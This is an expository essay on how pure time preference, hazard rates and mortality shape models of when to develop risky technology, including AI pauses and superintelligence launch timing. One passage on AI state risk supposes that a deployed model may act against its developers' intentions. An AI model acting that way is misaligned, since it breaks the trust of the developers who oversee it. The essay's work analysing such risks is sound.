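# Discounting and the timing of risky technological progress

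## The choice between speed and safety, and the terms used to model it

New technology raises living standards, but some of it may endanger civilization's survival. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how fast a society should develop such technology and how much it should give up for protection. Most of these models give less weight to welfare the later it comes, so the generations with the most to lose from a catastrophe count for less than people alive today. Nobody has measured the size of the danger, so the researchers mostly assume it and then examine which assumptions affect the answer.

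Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the case for slowing development for the sake of survival back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and also find it in the 2023 calls to pause AI development. More recent proposals are quantitative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. The economist Gan (2026) analyses the group's plan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

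The disaster at issue is an existential catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner define as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The definition excludes smaller disasters, from which people recover.

### Two decisions

In these models, a planner chooses on behalf of a whole society. The planner may be able to speed technology up or slow it down, and may also be able to give up consumption for safety. A society can do either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a slowdown is often proposed as a safety measure.

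Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the choice between speed and safety with two variables. The first, A, is the level of technology, measured by the most society could consume. The second, x, is the share of that potential people actually consume, so consumption is C = A·x. The rest goes to safety, either as services such as pandemic detection or as output lost when governments ban dangerous production methods. In the version they simulate, the danger per year is proportional to A·x².

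Suppose technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, both consumption and danger double. If they consume only 71 percent of the new potential, the danger stays the same and consumption still rises by 41 percent. If they keep consumption at its old level, the danger falls by half. The same progress can therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on x, the share of potential consumption that people use.

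Published models rarely let a planner choose both speed and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have the planner set the safety policy x while technology grows at a given rate, then vary that rate to see how it affects survival. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) does roughly the reverse, and in its simplest model the planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI that speeds up growth but has no way to make the AI safer. Jones lists spending on AI safety, and delaying until the risk has fallen, among the considerations he leaves out.

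Gan illustrates the separation with computing power. In his main scenario, an AI company normally uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. A regulator could order the company to move compute from customers to safety research, which would not change the pace of capability research. Or the regulator could order a pause in capability research. The company could then use all its compute to serve customers, in which case nobody would learn anything about safety during the pause, or it could put the freed compute into safety research. How much protection the pause provides depends on how productive that research is, and Gan stresses that nobody knows this.

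Acceleration here means moving faster along a given path, with the order of inventions unchanged. Supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens is a different policy, because it changes which technology comes first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that such selective policies may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

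The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H. The probability of surviving the period is then

S = e^(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative risk is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is lower than the cumulative risk because each month's hazard applies only if civilization has survived until then. The difference hardly matters for small risks, but it matters for large ones because cumulative risk can exceed 1. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

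Over an unlimited future, survival depends on whether the cumulative hazard H stays finite. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 90 percent, but H grows by 0.1 every century, so the chance of surviving forever is zero and the expected wait for catastrophe is 1,000 years. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every fifty years, H totals only about 0.07 over all future time, and civilization has a 93 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A falling hazard does not always keep H finite, since a hazard that declines in proportion to 1/t still adds up to infinity. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world is on track to grow ever safer.

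### What extra consumption is worth

To set a gain in income against a chance of extinction, a planner needs both on one scale. That scale is utility, a measure of the welfare people get from their consumption in a given year. The usual formula, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt, is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or u(C) = ln C when γ = 1.

γ is the curvature of utility, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

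Utility has an upper limit only when γ is greater than 1. The exponent 1 − γ is then negative, so C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility approaches 1/(γ − 1) without reaching it. At γ = 2, for example, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/C, so utility always stays below 1.

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility, whether the person is poor or rich. At γ = 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units, the next doubling adds 0.25, and the one after that adds 0.125. All later doublings combined, however many there are, add no more utility than the first.

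The zero point of utility also matters when a planner compares life with death, although in most of economics adding a constant to everybody's utility changes no decisions. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, so a year of life has positive utility if it is better than being dead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose their units so that life at a consumption level of 1 is as good as death. The loss from a catastrophe in these models is therefore exactly the welfare that people would otherwise have had, and the models do not represent outcomes worse than extinction.

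Jones models the same thing by adding a constant to utility, chosen to match what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of forty remaining years. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. On this calibration, with today's consumption as the unit, a year of life now has a utility of 6. Doubling income adds 0.69 (about 12 percent) at γ = 1 and 0.5 (about 8 percent) at γ = 2. The two cases differ little for one doubling but diverge when the gains are enormous, because at γ = 2 even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7.

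The calibration also implies that life is better than death only above a certain level of consumption. With γ = 2, that level is a seventh of the present average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 1, it is about $100 a year. Both figures come from extending a curve fitted at American incomes, not from observing how very poor people value their lives. The ceiling on utility is a similar extrapolation to very high incomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 as a central value from macroeconomics and cite several empirical studies for a value above 1, but such evidence can only come from behaviour at incomes that people have actually had.

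### Putting discounting and hazard together

The remaining ingredient is the discount rate. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later. Welfare t years away gets the weight e^(−ρt). It also arrives only if civilization is still there, which under a constant hazard has the probability e^(−δt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ+δ)t), and adding up a constant yearly welfare u over all future time gives

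value of the future = u / (ρ + δ).

Without any hazard, this is u/ρ, as in Jones's simplest model. The table sets δ at 0.1 percent a year, roughly the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose for the present hazard to match a much-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Its last column gives the largest share of yearly welfare, δ/(ρ + δ), that a planner would give up forever to eliminate the hazard.

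| Discount rate ρ | Value of the future with δ = 0.1% | Value with no hazard | Share of welfare worth giving up to remove the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 u | infinite | any share short of all |
| 0.1% a year | 500 u | 1,000 u | 50% |
| 2% a year | about 48 u | 50 u | about 5% |

A planner who discounts at 2 percent values the whole future at only fifty years of present welfare, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing it makes little difference. For a planner who does not discount, only the hazard keeps the value of the future finite. The two planners therefore disagree greatly about safety, even though they agree about how dangerous the world is.

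ρ and δ have the same effect in the formula, which can mislead, because safety measures can lower δ but cannot make a planner more patient. A modeler can also count one danger twice, since death is itself a common reason for discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on extinction risk and the incentive to prevent it, describes a model by Olivier Blanchard in which mortality produces exponential discounting even without impatience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the double count by reserving δ for catastrophes that people cause. Their ρ may include natural extinction risk, such as an asteroid strike, along with pure time preference. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that this natural risk is less than one in 870,000 a year, so it can account for almost none of a 2 percent discount rate.

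Ordinary mortality also enters additively. If each person faces a yearly death rate m on top of the extinction hazard δ, the chance of living another T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters to that person. Jones accepts that his planner therefore treats the certain death of a tenth of the population the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. He also notes that many people feel the second is worse, and that accounting for this could make the planner more cautious.

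### Danger from staying and danger from moving

So far δ has been a number per year. Its source greatly affects the timing of technology, and the literature distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk accrues for each year spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which some authors, including Gan, call step risk, comes from moving to a new level. *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but says some mentions predate the book.

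Gan illustrates both kinds of risk with mountaineering. A climber who stays in a high camp faces state risk, because storms and thin air pose some danger every day, and a second week there adds as much danger as the first. The other kind is the danger of climbing the next stretch, which depends on the stretch itself.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a set of slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons as an example of state risk. Each year that the weapons exist brings another chance of war. Their examples of transition risk include building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. If the AI proves harmless, the danger from that step is over.

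A state hazard of 0.1 percent a year produces a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe over fifty years and 9.5 percent over a hundred. For transition risk, the simplest assumption is that the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, so moving twice as fast doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years. Cumulative transition risk then depends only on how far technology advances. Delay by itself lets state risk build up but, on this assumption, does not change the transition risk of a given advance.

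A single technology can carry both state risk and transition risk. Gan identifies both in AI. A company runs state risk by operating its current model, which may act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, and transition risk by training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. During a pause, the transition risk stops but the state risk continues.

### Where the models come from

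The hazard rate came to this field from environmental economics. Gan traces it to work by Cropper in 1976, Clarke and Reed in 1994, Tsur and Zemel in 1996 and Polasky and colleagues in 2011, who modelled catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. Growth economists added rising income and the value of life. Stokey showed in 1998 how environmental damage could rise and then fall as an economy develops, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner modelled their hazard function closely on her damage function. Jones's 2016 growth model represented research as a game of Russian roulette, in which any new technology might be deadly. Aschenbrenner extended that framework to existential risk, and Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applied the trade-off to AI. Gan adds a second stock, knowledge about safety, which the company must build with the same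 compute that it uses to advance its models.

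## Ways of giving the present more weight

Economists and philosophers use the word "discounting" for at least five practices. Whether a planner should discount at 2 percent a year or not at all depends on the reason for discounting.

| Reason for discounting | What loses weight | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference over generations | Welfare, merely because it comes later | 0 to 2% a year |
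| Chance of extinction | Welfare, because nobody may be there to enjoy it | 0.1% a year |
| Falling marginal utility | Extra consumption only, because later people are richer | 1.3 to 4% a year |
| Mortality of people now alive | Welfare of existing people, because they may have died | 2.5% a year |
| Person-affecting view | All welfare of people not yet born | Zero weight at every date |

The ranges for pure time preference and marginal utility span the values in the official guidance and academic work from 2003 to 2008 that the philosopher Greaves compares in *Discounting for climate change*. The extinction figure is Nicholas Stern's, and the mortality figure corresponds to an average of forty remaining years of life. Unlike the others, falling marginal utility leaves the weight of welfare unchanged, and confusing it with them causes the most serious errors in models of extinction.

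### Discounting consumption without discounting welfare

Suppose people give up some consumption today so that their successors have more in t years. Pure time preference shrinks the weight of the successors' welfare to e^(−ρt). If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, the successors are also richer by a factor of e^(gt). With curvature γ, an extra dollar therefore does them less good by a factor of e^(−γgt). Multiplying the two factors gives a discount rate on consumption of

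r = ρ + γg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the founding paper on optimal saving in 1928. A small investment raises total welfare if its yearly return exceeds r.

With g at 2 percent and γ at 2, the second term discounts extra future consumption by 4 percent a year. A year of life instead gains value as people grow richer. On Jones's calibration, its value rises from 6 to 6.5 units of utility when consumption doubles, which takes about 35 years. Growth therefore makes survival more important and adding to future consumption less urgent.

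Applying a consumption discount rate to survival produces a large error. At r = 5 percent, anything a century away keeps 0.7 percent of its weight. If only 1 percentage point of that rate is pure time preference, the welfare of people a century away should keep 37 percent.

In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the marginal-utility term suits only very small changes in a person's wealth. Extinction is far from a small change, so a planner has to compare total utility with and without it. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) separates the ethical argument for pure time preference from the economic argument from growth, and considers a discount rate based on either one misleading for climate policy.

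According to Greaves, Stern accepts the ethical case for a zero rate of pure time preference but adds 0.1 percent a year for the chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change. That makes sense for a study of carbon emissions, which takes the other dangers as given. The figure is at least 870 times the natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, so nearly all of it must represent dangers that people create. In a model where the planner can reduce those dangers, the 0.1 percent belongs in the hazard rate δ, leaving Stern's ρ at zero.

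### Whether later welfare should count for less

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow, 1995) quotes this passage alongside similar verdicts from Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod and Robert Solow. All four share a commitment to impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same, so the date alone cannot change its value.

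Cowen has an argument that does not rely on this intuition. Greaves illustrates the argument with a woman named Sarah, who could live either in this century or the next. If she would be slightly better off in the next and nobody else would be affected, the later life seems plainly better. A planner with positive time preference may have to disagree, because at a rate of 1 percent a year, Sarah's life would have to contain 2.7 times as much welfare to make up for starting a hundred years later.

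If a discount rate of 1 percent also applies to the past, a death a century ago was 2.7 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If the rate applies only to the future, the planner's judgements change as time passes. Someone who discounts at 2 percent prefers 100 units of welfare now to 180 units in thirty years. Thirty years later, the same person weighs past and present welfare equally and regrets the choice, despite having learned nothing new.

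Policymakers who rely on a discount rate have a reason to think that the present generation need not make sacrifices for later ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) that the rate is unjustified.

Defenders of pure time preference often reply that morality does not require complete impartiality. People may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants over remote ones. Parfit and Cowen answered that this argument confuses value with duty. A person can accept that a stranger's welfare is worth as much as a friend's without accepting a duty to maximize the total. Defenders can reply that their welfare function is meant to identify the most advisable policy, not to measure impartial value. Greaves reports that critics still doubt whether a single discounted sum is a sensible way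 to express a permission to favour one's own.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends a positive discount rate by appealing to special obligations, which he suggests many moral philosophers have neglected. He considers Parfit's objection that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. Parents may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, but they may not poison a river because only strangers live downstream. The objection matters a great deal for catastrophes, at least when they cut lives short, but it applies less clearly to people who would never exist. A constant rate also requires the tie between generations to weaken by the same percentage every year, forever, and it is not obvious that family feeling weakens this way.

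The appeal to family is even harder to defend because generations overlap. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that a planner with pure time preference must favour older people over younger ones who are alive at the same time. At a rate of 3 percent, a child's lifetime counts for less than half as much as that of a parent born 25 years earlier, which special obligations to one's children would hardly justify.

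### The sacrifice that a zero rate demands

Arrow accepts that impartiality is reasonable but rejects a zero rate because of the sacrifice it would require. He imagines an investment open only to the first generation, in which each unit given up yields a small income for every later generation, forever. A planner with no time preference would weigh a finite loss against infinitely many gains and conclude that the first generation should always invest more, unless it is already investing its entire income.

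Even when every generation can invest, each would still have to save a large share of its income. In a simple model where capital earns a fixed return, Ramsey found that the best share of income to save is 1/γ. According to Arrow, estimates of γ are 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income. He considers this an unacceptable strain on any generation and settles, very tentatively, on a pure time preference rate of about 1 percent.

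Arrow's remedy of adding time preference lowers the best saving share less than one might expect. In the same model, the share becomes (R − ρ)/(Rγ), where R is the return on capital, ρ is the rate of time preference and γ measures how sharply utility curves. If R is 5 percent and γ is 1.5, raising ρ from 0 to 1 percent lowers the share from 67 to 53 percent, still far more than people save. Keeping ρ at zero and raising γ to 3 would lower it to 33 percent. Greaves cites several economists who conclude from this that utility is more sharply curved than Arrow assumed. Others point out that technical progress makes later people richer anyway, which reduces how much people today should save for them.

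Raising γ, the curvature of the utility function, does not remove the corresponding demand for safety. A planner with no time preference would make a near-total sacrifice to eliminate a permanent hazard, and because that sacrifice is already measured in welfare, γ cannot reduce it. The excessive-sacrifice argument is therefore harder to answer for extinction than for saving. However, safety also protects the people who pay for it, whereas saving mostly benefits people richer than those who save.

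Some theorists favour a positive rate because an undiscounted sum of welfare over an infinite future may have no finite value, which would leave the planner unable to compare policies. The economist Partha Dasgupta replies that any positive rate, however tiny, solves this problem, so it is no reason to choose 1 or 2 percent in particular. Greaves considers this reply perhaps the most powerful in practice.

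### Stern, Nordhaus and market interest rates

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed Stern's 2007 review, which recommended immediate and widespread cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus favoured increasing efforts gradually. The difference in their discount rates explains almost all of the disagreement.

| | ρ | γ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
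| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |

At these rates, a dollar of climate damage a hundred years from now is worth about 25 cents today to Stern and less than 1 cent to Nordhaus. Only 0.9 points of the 3.6-percentage-point gap between their rates come from ρ. The rest comes from assumptions about growth and the value of extra consumption, which are not reasons to discount survival. The difference in ρ still matters, because a constant stream of welfare is worth 100 years of present welfare at Nordhaus's ρ and 1,000 years at Stern's.

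Nordhaus argued that the discount rate can be inferred from market returns without settling the ethics. He cited real returns on investment of around 6 percent. Even if the true return were only 4 percent, he said, matching it would require raising ρ to 2.7 percent or γ to 3, with Stern's other values unchanged. He also accused Stern of overriding the public's choices from the lofty position of a world planner. Martin Weitzman called Stern's approach paternalistic.

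Market returns cannot settle the value of survival, as Nordhaus's own example shows. The same 4 percent return is compatible with a ρ of 2.7 percent or 0.1 percent. This difference doesn't affect the assessment of a small climate project, which uses only r, but a planner's assessment of extinction risk depends almost entirely on it.

The market figure is also open to question, even if market returns should set the discount rate. Arrow notes that for twenty years the United States government required a 10 percent return from public investments, and then 7 percent from 1992, based on corporate profits. Those profits include a reward for risk, whereas short-term treasury bills returned about 1 percent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

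People's savings decisions also don't clearly show how they think later generations should be treated. Greaves distinguishes between discounting one's own later years and discounting somebody else's life, and evidence that people do the first is little evidence about the second. People also disagree about whom a government serves. Stephen Marglin, writing in 1963, took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, while Pigou regarded it as a trustee for the unborn as well. An appeal to observed preferences is therefore convincing only to someone who already accepts Marglin's view.

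High returns do matter when choosing between investments. If one project returns 3 percent and another returns 6, the second leaves later people better off, whatever ρ is. This gives a planner a reason to choose the second project, but no reason to consume the money instead.

### How much delay a gain in safety is worth

Pure time preference gives a simple exchange rate between delay and risk. Suppose a society can make a one-off transition to a new technology, and almost all the welfare it could ever have lies on the far side. Let V be the value of that future at the moment the transition succeeds. A planner who goes ahead now, with a probability S₀ of survival, expects S₀·V. A planner who waits Δ years and thereby raises the probability to S₁ expects e^(−ρΔ)·S₁·V. Waiting pays if

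S₁/S₀ > e^(ρΔ), which is the same as Δ < ln(S₁/S₀)/ρ.

At ρ = 2 percent, a 1 percent relative gain in the chance of survival, such as from 90 to 90.9 percent, justifies a delay of about half a year. When the gain is measured in percentage points, the justified delay depends on the starting point. An increase from 90 to 91 percent justifies a delay of nearly seven months, while an increase from 10 to 11 percent justifies almost five years because it is a 10 percent relative gain.

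| Discount rate | Delay worth a 1% relative gain in survival | Delay worth removing a 10% risk | Delay worth removing a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10 years | 105 years | 693 years |
| 1% a year | 1 year | 10.5 years | 69 years |
| 2% a year | 6 months | 5.3 years | 35 years |
| 4.5% a year | under 3 months | 2.3 years | 15 years |

A planner who discounts at 2 percent and faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would thus wait little more than five years even if waiting were certain to remove the danger. That is a surprisingly short time, and it depends heavily on the assumption that life before the transition counts for almost nothing by comparison. If it does count, waiting costs less. Suppose a year of life before the transition is worth a fraction k of a year afterwards, with k below S₀. The longest worthwhile delay is then

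ln[(S₁ − k)/(S₀ − k)]/ρ.

If life afterwards is twice as good, k is 0.5, and the gain from 90 to 90.9 percent justifies waiting about thirteen months. Jones's calibration with γ = 2 gives a k of 6/7 for unlimited consumption, and the same gain then justifies waiting nine and a half years. So impatience shortens the wait only if life afterwards is much better.

Without discounting, a given reduction in risk justifies a much longer delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people the local supercluster of galaxies could support. On his most cautious assumptions, it has 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people around each, and each second of delay in settling it forgoes more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom nonetheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could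 realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million" years is right on his assumptions, since he speaks of a future lasting billions of years. If the settled future would last a billion years at a constant rate of welfare, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of its value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point increases the expected value by at least 1 percent, and by more if survival was doubtful to begin with. Bostrom's figure is at least 20 million times the half-year delay that a planner who discounts at 2 percent would accept.

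Even slight discounting closes most of this gap. At 0.1 percent a year, a 1 percent relative gain in safety justifies a delay of only ten years. Bostrom is right that the wasted potential would still be enormous with some discounting, but the length of delay that can be justified is far more sensitive to the discount rate. He also calculates the acceptable delay as if nothing could go wrong during it. If natural extinction risk were one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit given by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the chance of lasting 10 million years would be about one in 100,000, and a 1 percent gain in safety would justify a wait of no more than about 8,700 years. For delays of a few decades, which he thinks are the ones that matter in practice, his preference for safety still holds after this correction if the other hazards during the wait are low enough.

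Bostrom did not claim that the conclusion holds on every ethical view. On a person-affecting view, extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by perhaps forty years on average. He ranks this loss with disasters such as world poverty and disease, as very important but not dominant. Some people now alive might live long enough to share in a far better future, but only if civilization survives and the technology arrives before they die, so safety has to be weighed against speed.

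### Mortality as a discount rate

If a person's yearly death rate m is 1/40, the chance of still being alive in Δ years, e^(−mΔ), falls by about 2.5 percent a year and reaches one half after 28 years. A planner who counts only existing people must multiply any benefit that arrives later by this chance, just as a planner with a time preference of 2.5 percent would. When nearly all the value lies after the transition, mortality and time preference simply add, and the longest worthwhile delay is

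Δ = ln(S₁/S₀)/(ρ + m).

With no time preference, a 1 percent relative gain in survival justifies a delay of a little under five months. With ρ at 2 percent, it justifies less than three (last row of the table above). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses the same mortality rate of 1/40 in a model of when to launch AI far beyond human ability, and treats it separately from pure time preference.

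Bostrom has good reason to treat mortality and time preference separately, because they have similar effects only until the transition. New medicine could then lower mortality, but a planner's impatience would continue. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stayed the same, a person without time preference would value that life at 1,400 years of present welfare, while someone who discounts at 2.5 percent would value it at only 39. In Bostrom's model without any gain in quality of life, raising mortality before the launch brings the best launch date forward, because people have more reason to hurry towards the longer life. Raising the discount rate pushes that date back, because it makes the longer life worth less to them.

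Mortality also does not justify discounting the welfare of a whole society over time, because a generational planner counts the people who are born as well as those who die. Mortality works as a discount rate only when combined with the person-affecting view, which gives no weight to people born later.

No yearly rate ρ can reproduce that view, because it counts a baby born yesterday in full, even for benefits eighty years away, and gives no weight to a baby due next year, even for benefits on the day of its birth. A figure of 2.5 percent also leaves out large differences among the living. For someone with ten years left, the rate is closer to 10 percent a year, so a 1 percent relative gain in safety is worth about five weeks of waiting, compared with about seven months for someone with sixty years left.

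### Repeated postponement

A planner with a constant discount rate can make a plan and keep to it, because the relative weight of two future dates depends only on the gap between them and does not change as they approach. The relative weight does change if the discount rate declines with distance, as people's rates often seem to. This pattern is usually called hyperbolic discounting. Imminent costs and benefits weigh heavily, while the difference between ten and eleven years hardly matters. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation.

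The simplest version gives full weight to the present year and half weight to every later year. Suppose a launch imposes a risk equivalent to losing 10 units of welfare in the year it happens and brings benefits of 15 units in later years. For a launch this year, the loss counts as 10 and the benefits count as 7.5, so the planner declines. For a launch next year, both get half weight, so the loss counts as 5 and the benefits count as 7.5, and the planner schedules the launch for then. When next year comes, the loss again counts as 10 and the benefits as 7.5, so the planner postpones the launch again, and the same thing happens every year after that.

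This is worse than regret over a past choice because, as Greaves points out, an agent who foresees a reversal has to decide what to do about it, for instance by making a commitment that is hard to undo. Declining rates need not come from weakness of will. Weitzman argued in 1998 that planners who are unsure of the right rate should average the discount factors. If 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely, the effective rate is about 3 percent over the first year but 1.3 percent over two centuries, because by then the 5 percent discount factor is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the average. His method provoked a long technical dispute, though Greaves finds broad agreement on something like his conclusion. The British government's 2003 guidance likewise recommended a rate of 1 percent for effects more than 200 years away. Such schedules can produce reversals if each new government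 restarts them from its own date.

A launch can be postponed even if every individual is consistent. Bostrom imagines that the people with influence over a launch are never very old or very sick, so each would prefer to wait for decades. Suppose the deciders are in their forties and want a launch in thirty years, when their deaths will be close. Thirty years later they have retired, and the new deciders are in their forties and want to wait another thirty. This is hard to avoid on a person-affecting view, because some of the people who will count in full by then are not yet born when the first group makes its plan, so they have no weight in it.

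Bostrom thinks competition among developers would probably prevent indefinite delay, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Repeated postponement can also work against safety. Arrow describes generations that would each like all their successors to be treated equally but will not sacrifice themselves completely for them. Each leaves part of the burden to the next, and saving ends up as if everyone had discounted the future at a constant rate. A costly safety programme, like a risky launch, has its drawbacks at the start and its benefits later, so decision-makers who keep putting off the launch may put off the programme as well.

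## When to take a one-off risk

Some dangers come only once, when a society first uses a new technology. The society can postpone that first use, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime, and a different catastrophe may come first. Delay is worthwhile only if it makes the first use safer, and the best length of delay depends on how fast the risk falls.

### A risk that waiting cannot lower

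In his 2026 analysis of superintelligence, Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and that a successful one leads to new medicine that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years. If P is the probability of failure, launching gives people a remaining life expectancy of (1 − P) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 when P is below 97 percent.

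Discounting changes this figure drastically. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. With pure time preference ρ, a life of quality q and death rate m is worth q/(m + ρ). Launching is then better than never launching if

P < 1 − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ).

Bostrom gives the version without the discount rate ρ. At a rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years count as 33 and the 40 years as 18. Success then multiplies the value of a life by 1.8 instead of 35, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent.

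| Discount rate ρ | Highest acceptable risk if later life is equally good | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% a year | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% a year | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% a year | 32% | 66% | 93% |

Discounting has less effect in the right-hand columns because better living conditions would begin on the day of the launch, while most of the extra years of life would come centuries later. The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much success would extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk at equal quality would be 33 percent without discounting and 15 percent at a 3 percent rate.

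With a fixed risk, postponing the launch is never the best choice. Suppose launching today is worth 10 units more than never launching. Launching in t years offers the same advantage, but only to those still alive, and an impatient planner also discounts it. Its value today is therefore 10 × e^(−(m0+ρ)t), which shrinks the longer the planner waits. If launching is worse than never launching, waiting reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, so the planner does best never to launch.

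### A risk that falls over time

If safety research lowers the risk, a planner may have good reason to wait. The simplest treatment is a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes as minimalist. In it, the planner wants civilization to get safely past the transition and gives no weight to welfare before it. Each year of waiting carries a background hazard δ of some other existential catastrophe, while the transition risk P falls at the safety progress rate r. This r is unrelated to the consumption discount rate in the Ramsey rule.

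If the launch comes after t years, civilization gets through with probability e^(−δt) × (1 − P). Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion δ. It also reduces the risk by rP, which raises the second factor by a proportion rP/(1 − P). The planner should wait until these two effects are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

P* = δ/(δ + r).

If the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105) and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the risk bar, below which the transition is worth making, is just under 1 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 38 years to fall that far.

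Pure time preference reduces the value of waiting in the same way as the background hazard, so a planner who discounts at rate ρ replaces δ with δ + ρ. If ρ is 2 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction at launch rises to about 17 percent, and the wait falls to ten and a half years. This planner accepts almost eighteen times as much risk as one who doesn't discount, although the two agree on all the facts.

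Without any safety progress, the bar in this model is 100 percent. A constant background hazard is certain to destroy civilization eventually, so a gamble with any chance of success is better than waiting. This assumes that life before the transition has no weight. A planner who values that life may prefer to keep it for as long as it lasts, as in the choice between launching now and never.

In the model, a government's interests can also diverge from humanity's. A government that fears a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction has a risk bar of about 9 percent, even if humanity as a whole faces a hazard of only 0.1 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, it would launch after 17 years instead of 38. Sharing a new safety technique with such a government could therefore backfire if it leads the government to launch before a more cautious party would have done so at lower risk.

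### Valuing the lives of people who wait

Bostrom's timing model adds what Binder's leaves out, the value of life before the launch. He takes the person-affecting view, so the main cost of waiting is the ordinary mortality of people now alive. If the risk starts at P0 and falls at rate r, launching after t years has an expected value of

E(t) = A × (1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − P0 × e^(−rt)),

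where B = m0 + ρ is the yearly cost of waiting, A = q0/(m0 + ρ) is the value of a life with no launch, and C = q1/(m1 + ρ) is the value of a life after a successful one. The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the value of success by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well.

Bostrom finds the best date by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, which gives P* = B(C − A)/[C(B + r)]. He does not write out the bar in terms of mortality and quality of life, but substituting his definitions of A, B and C gives

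P* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r).

The planner waits until the risk falls to P*, which takes ln(P0/P*)/r years, and then launches. If the risk starts below P*, the planner launches immediately.

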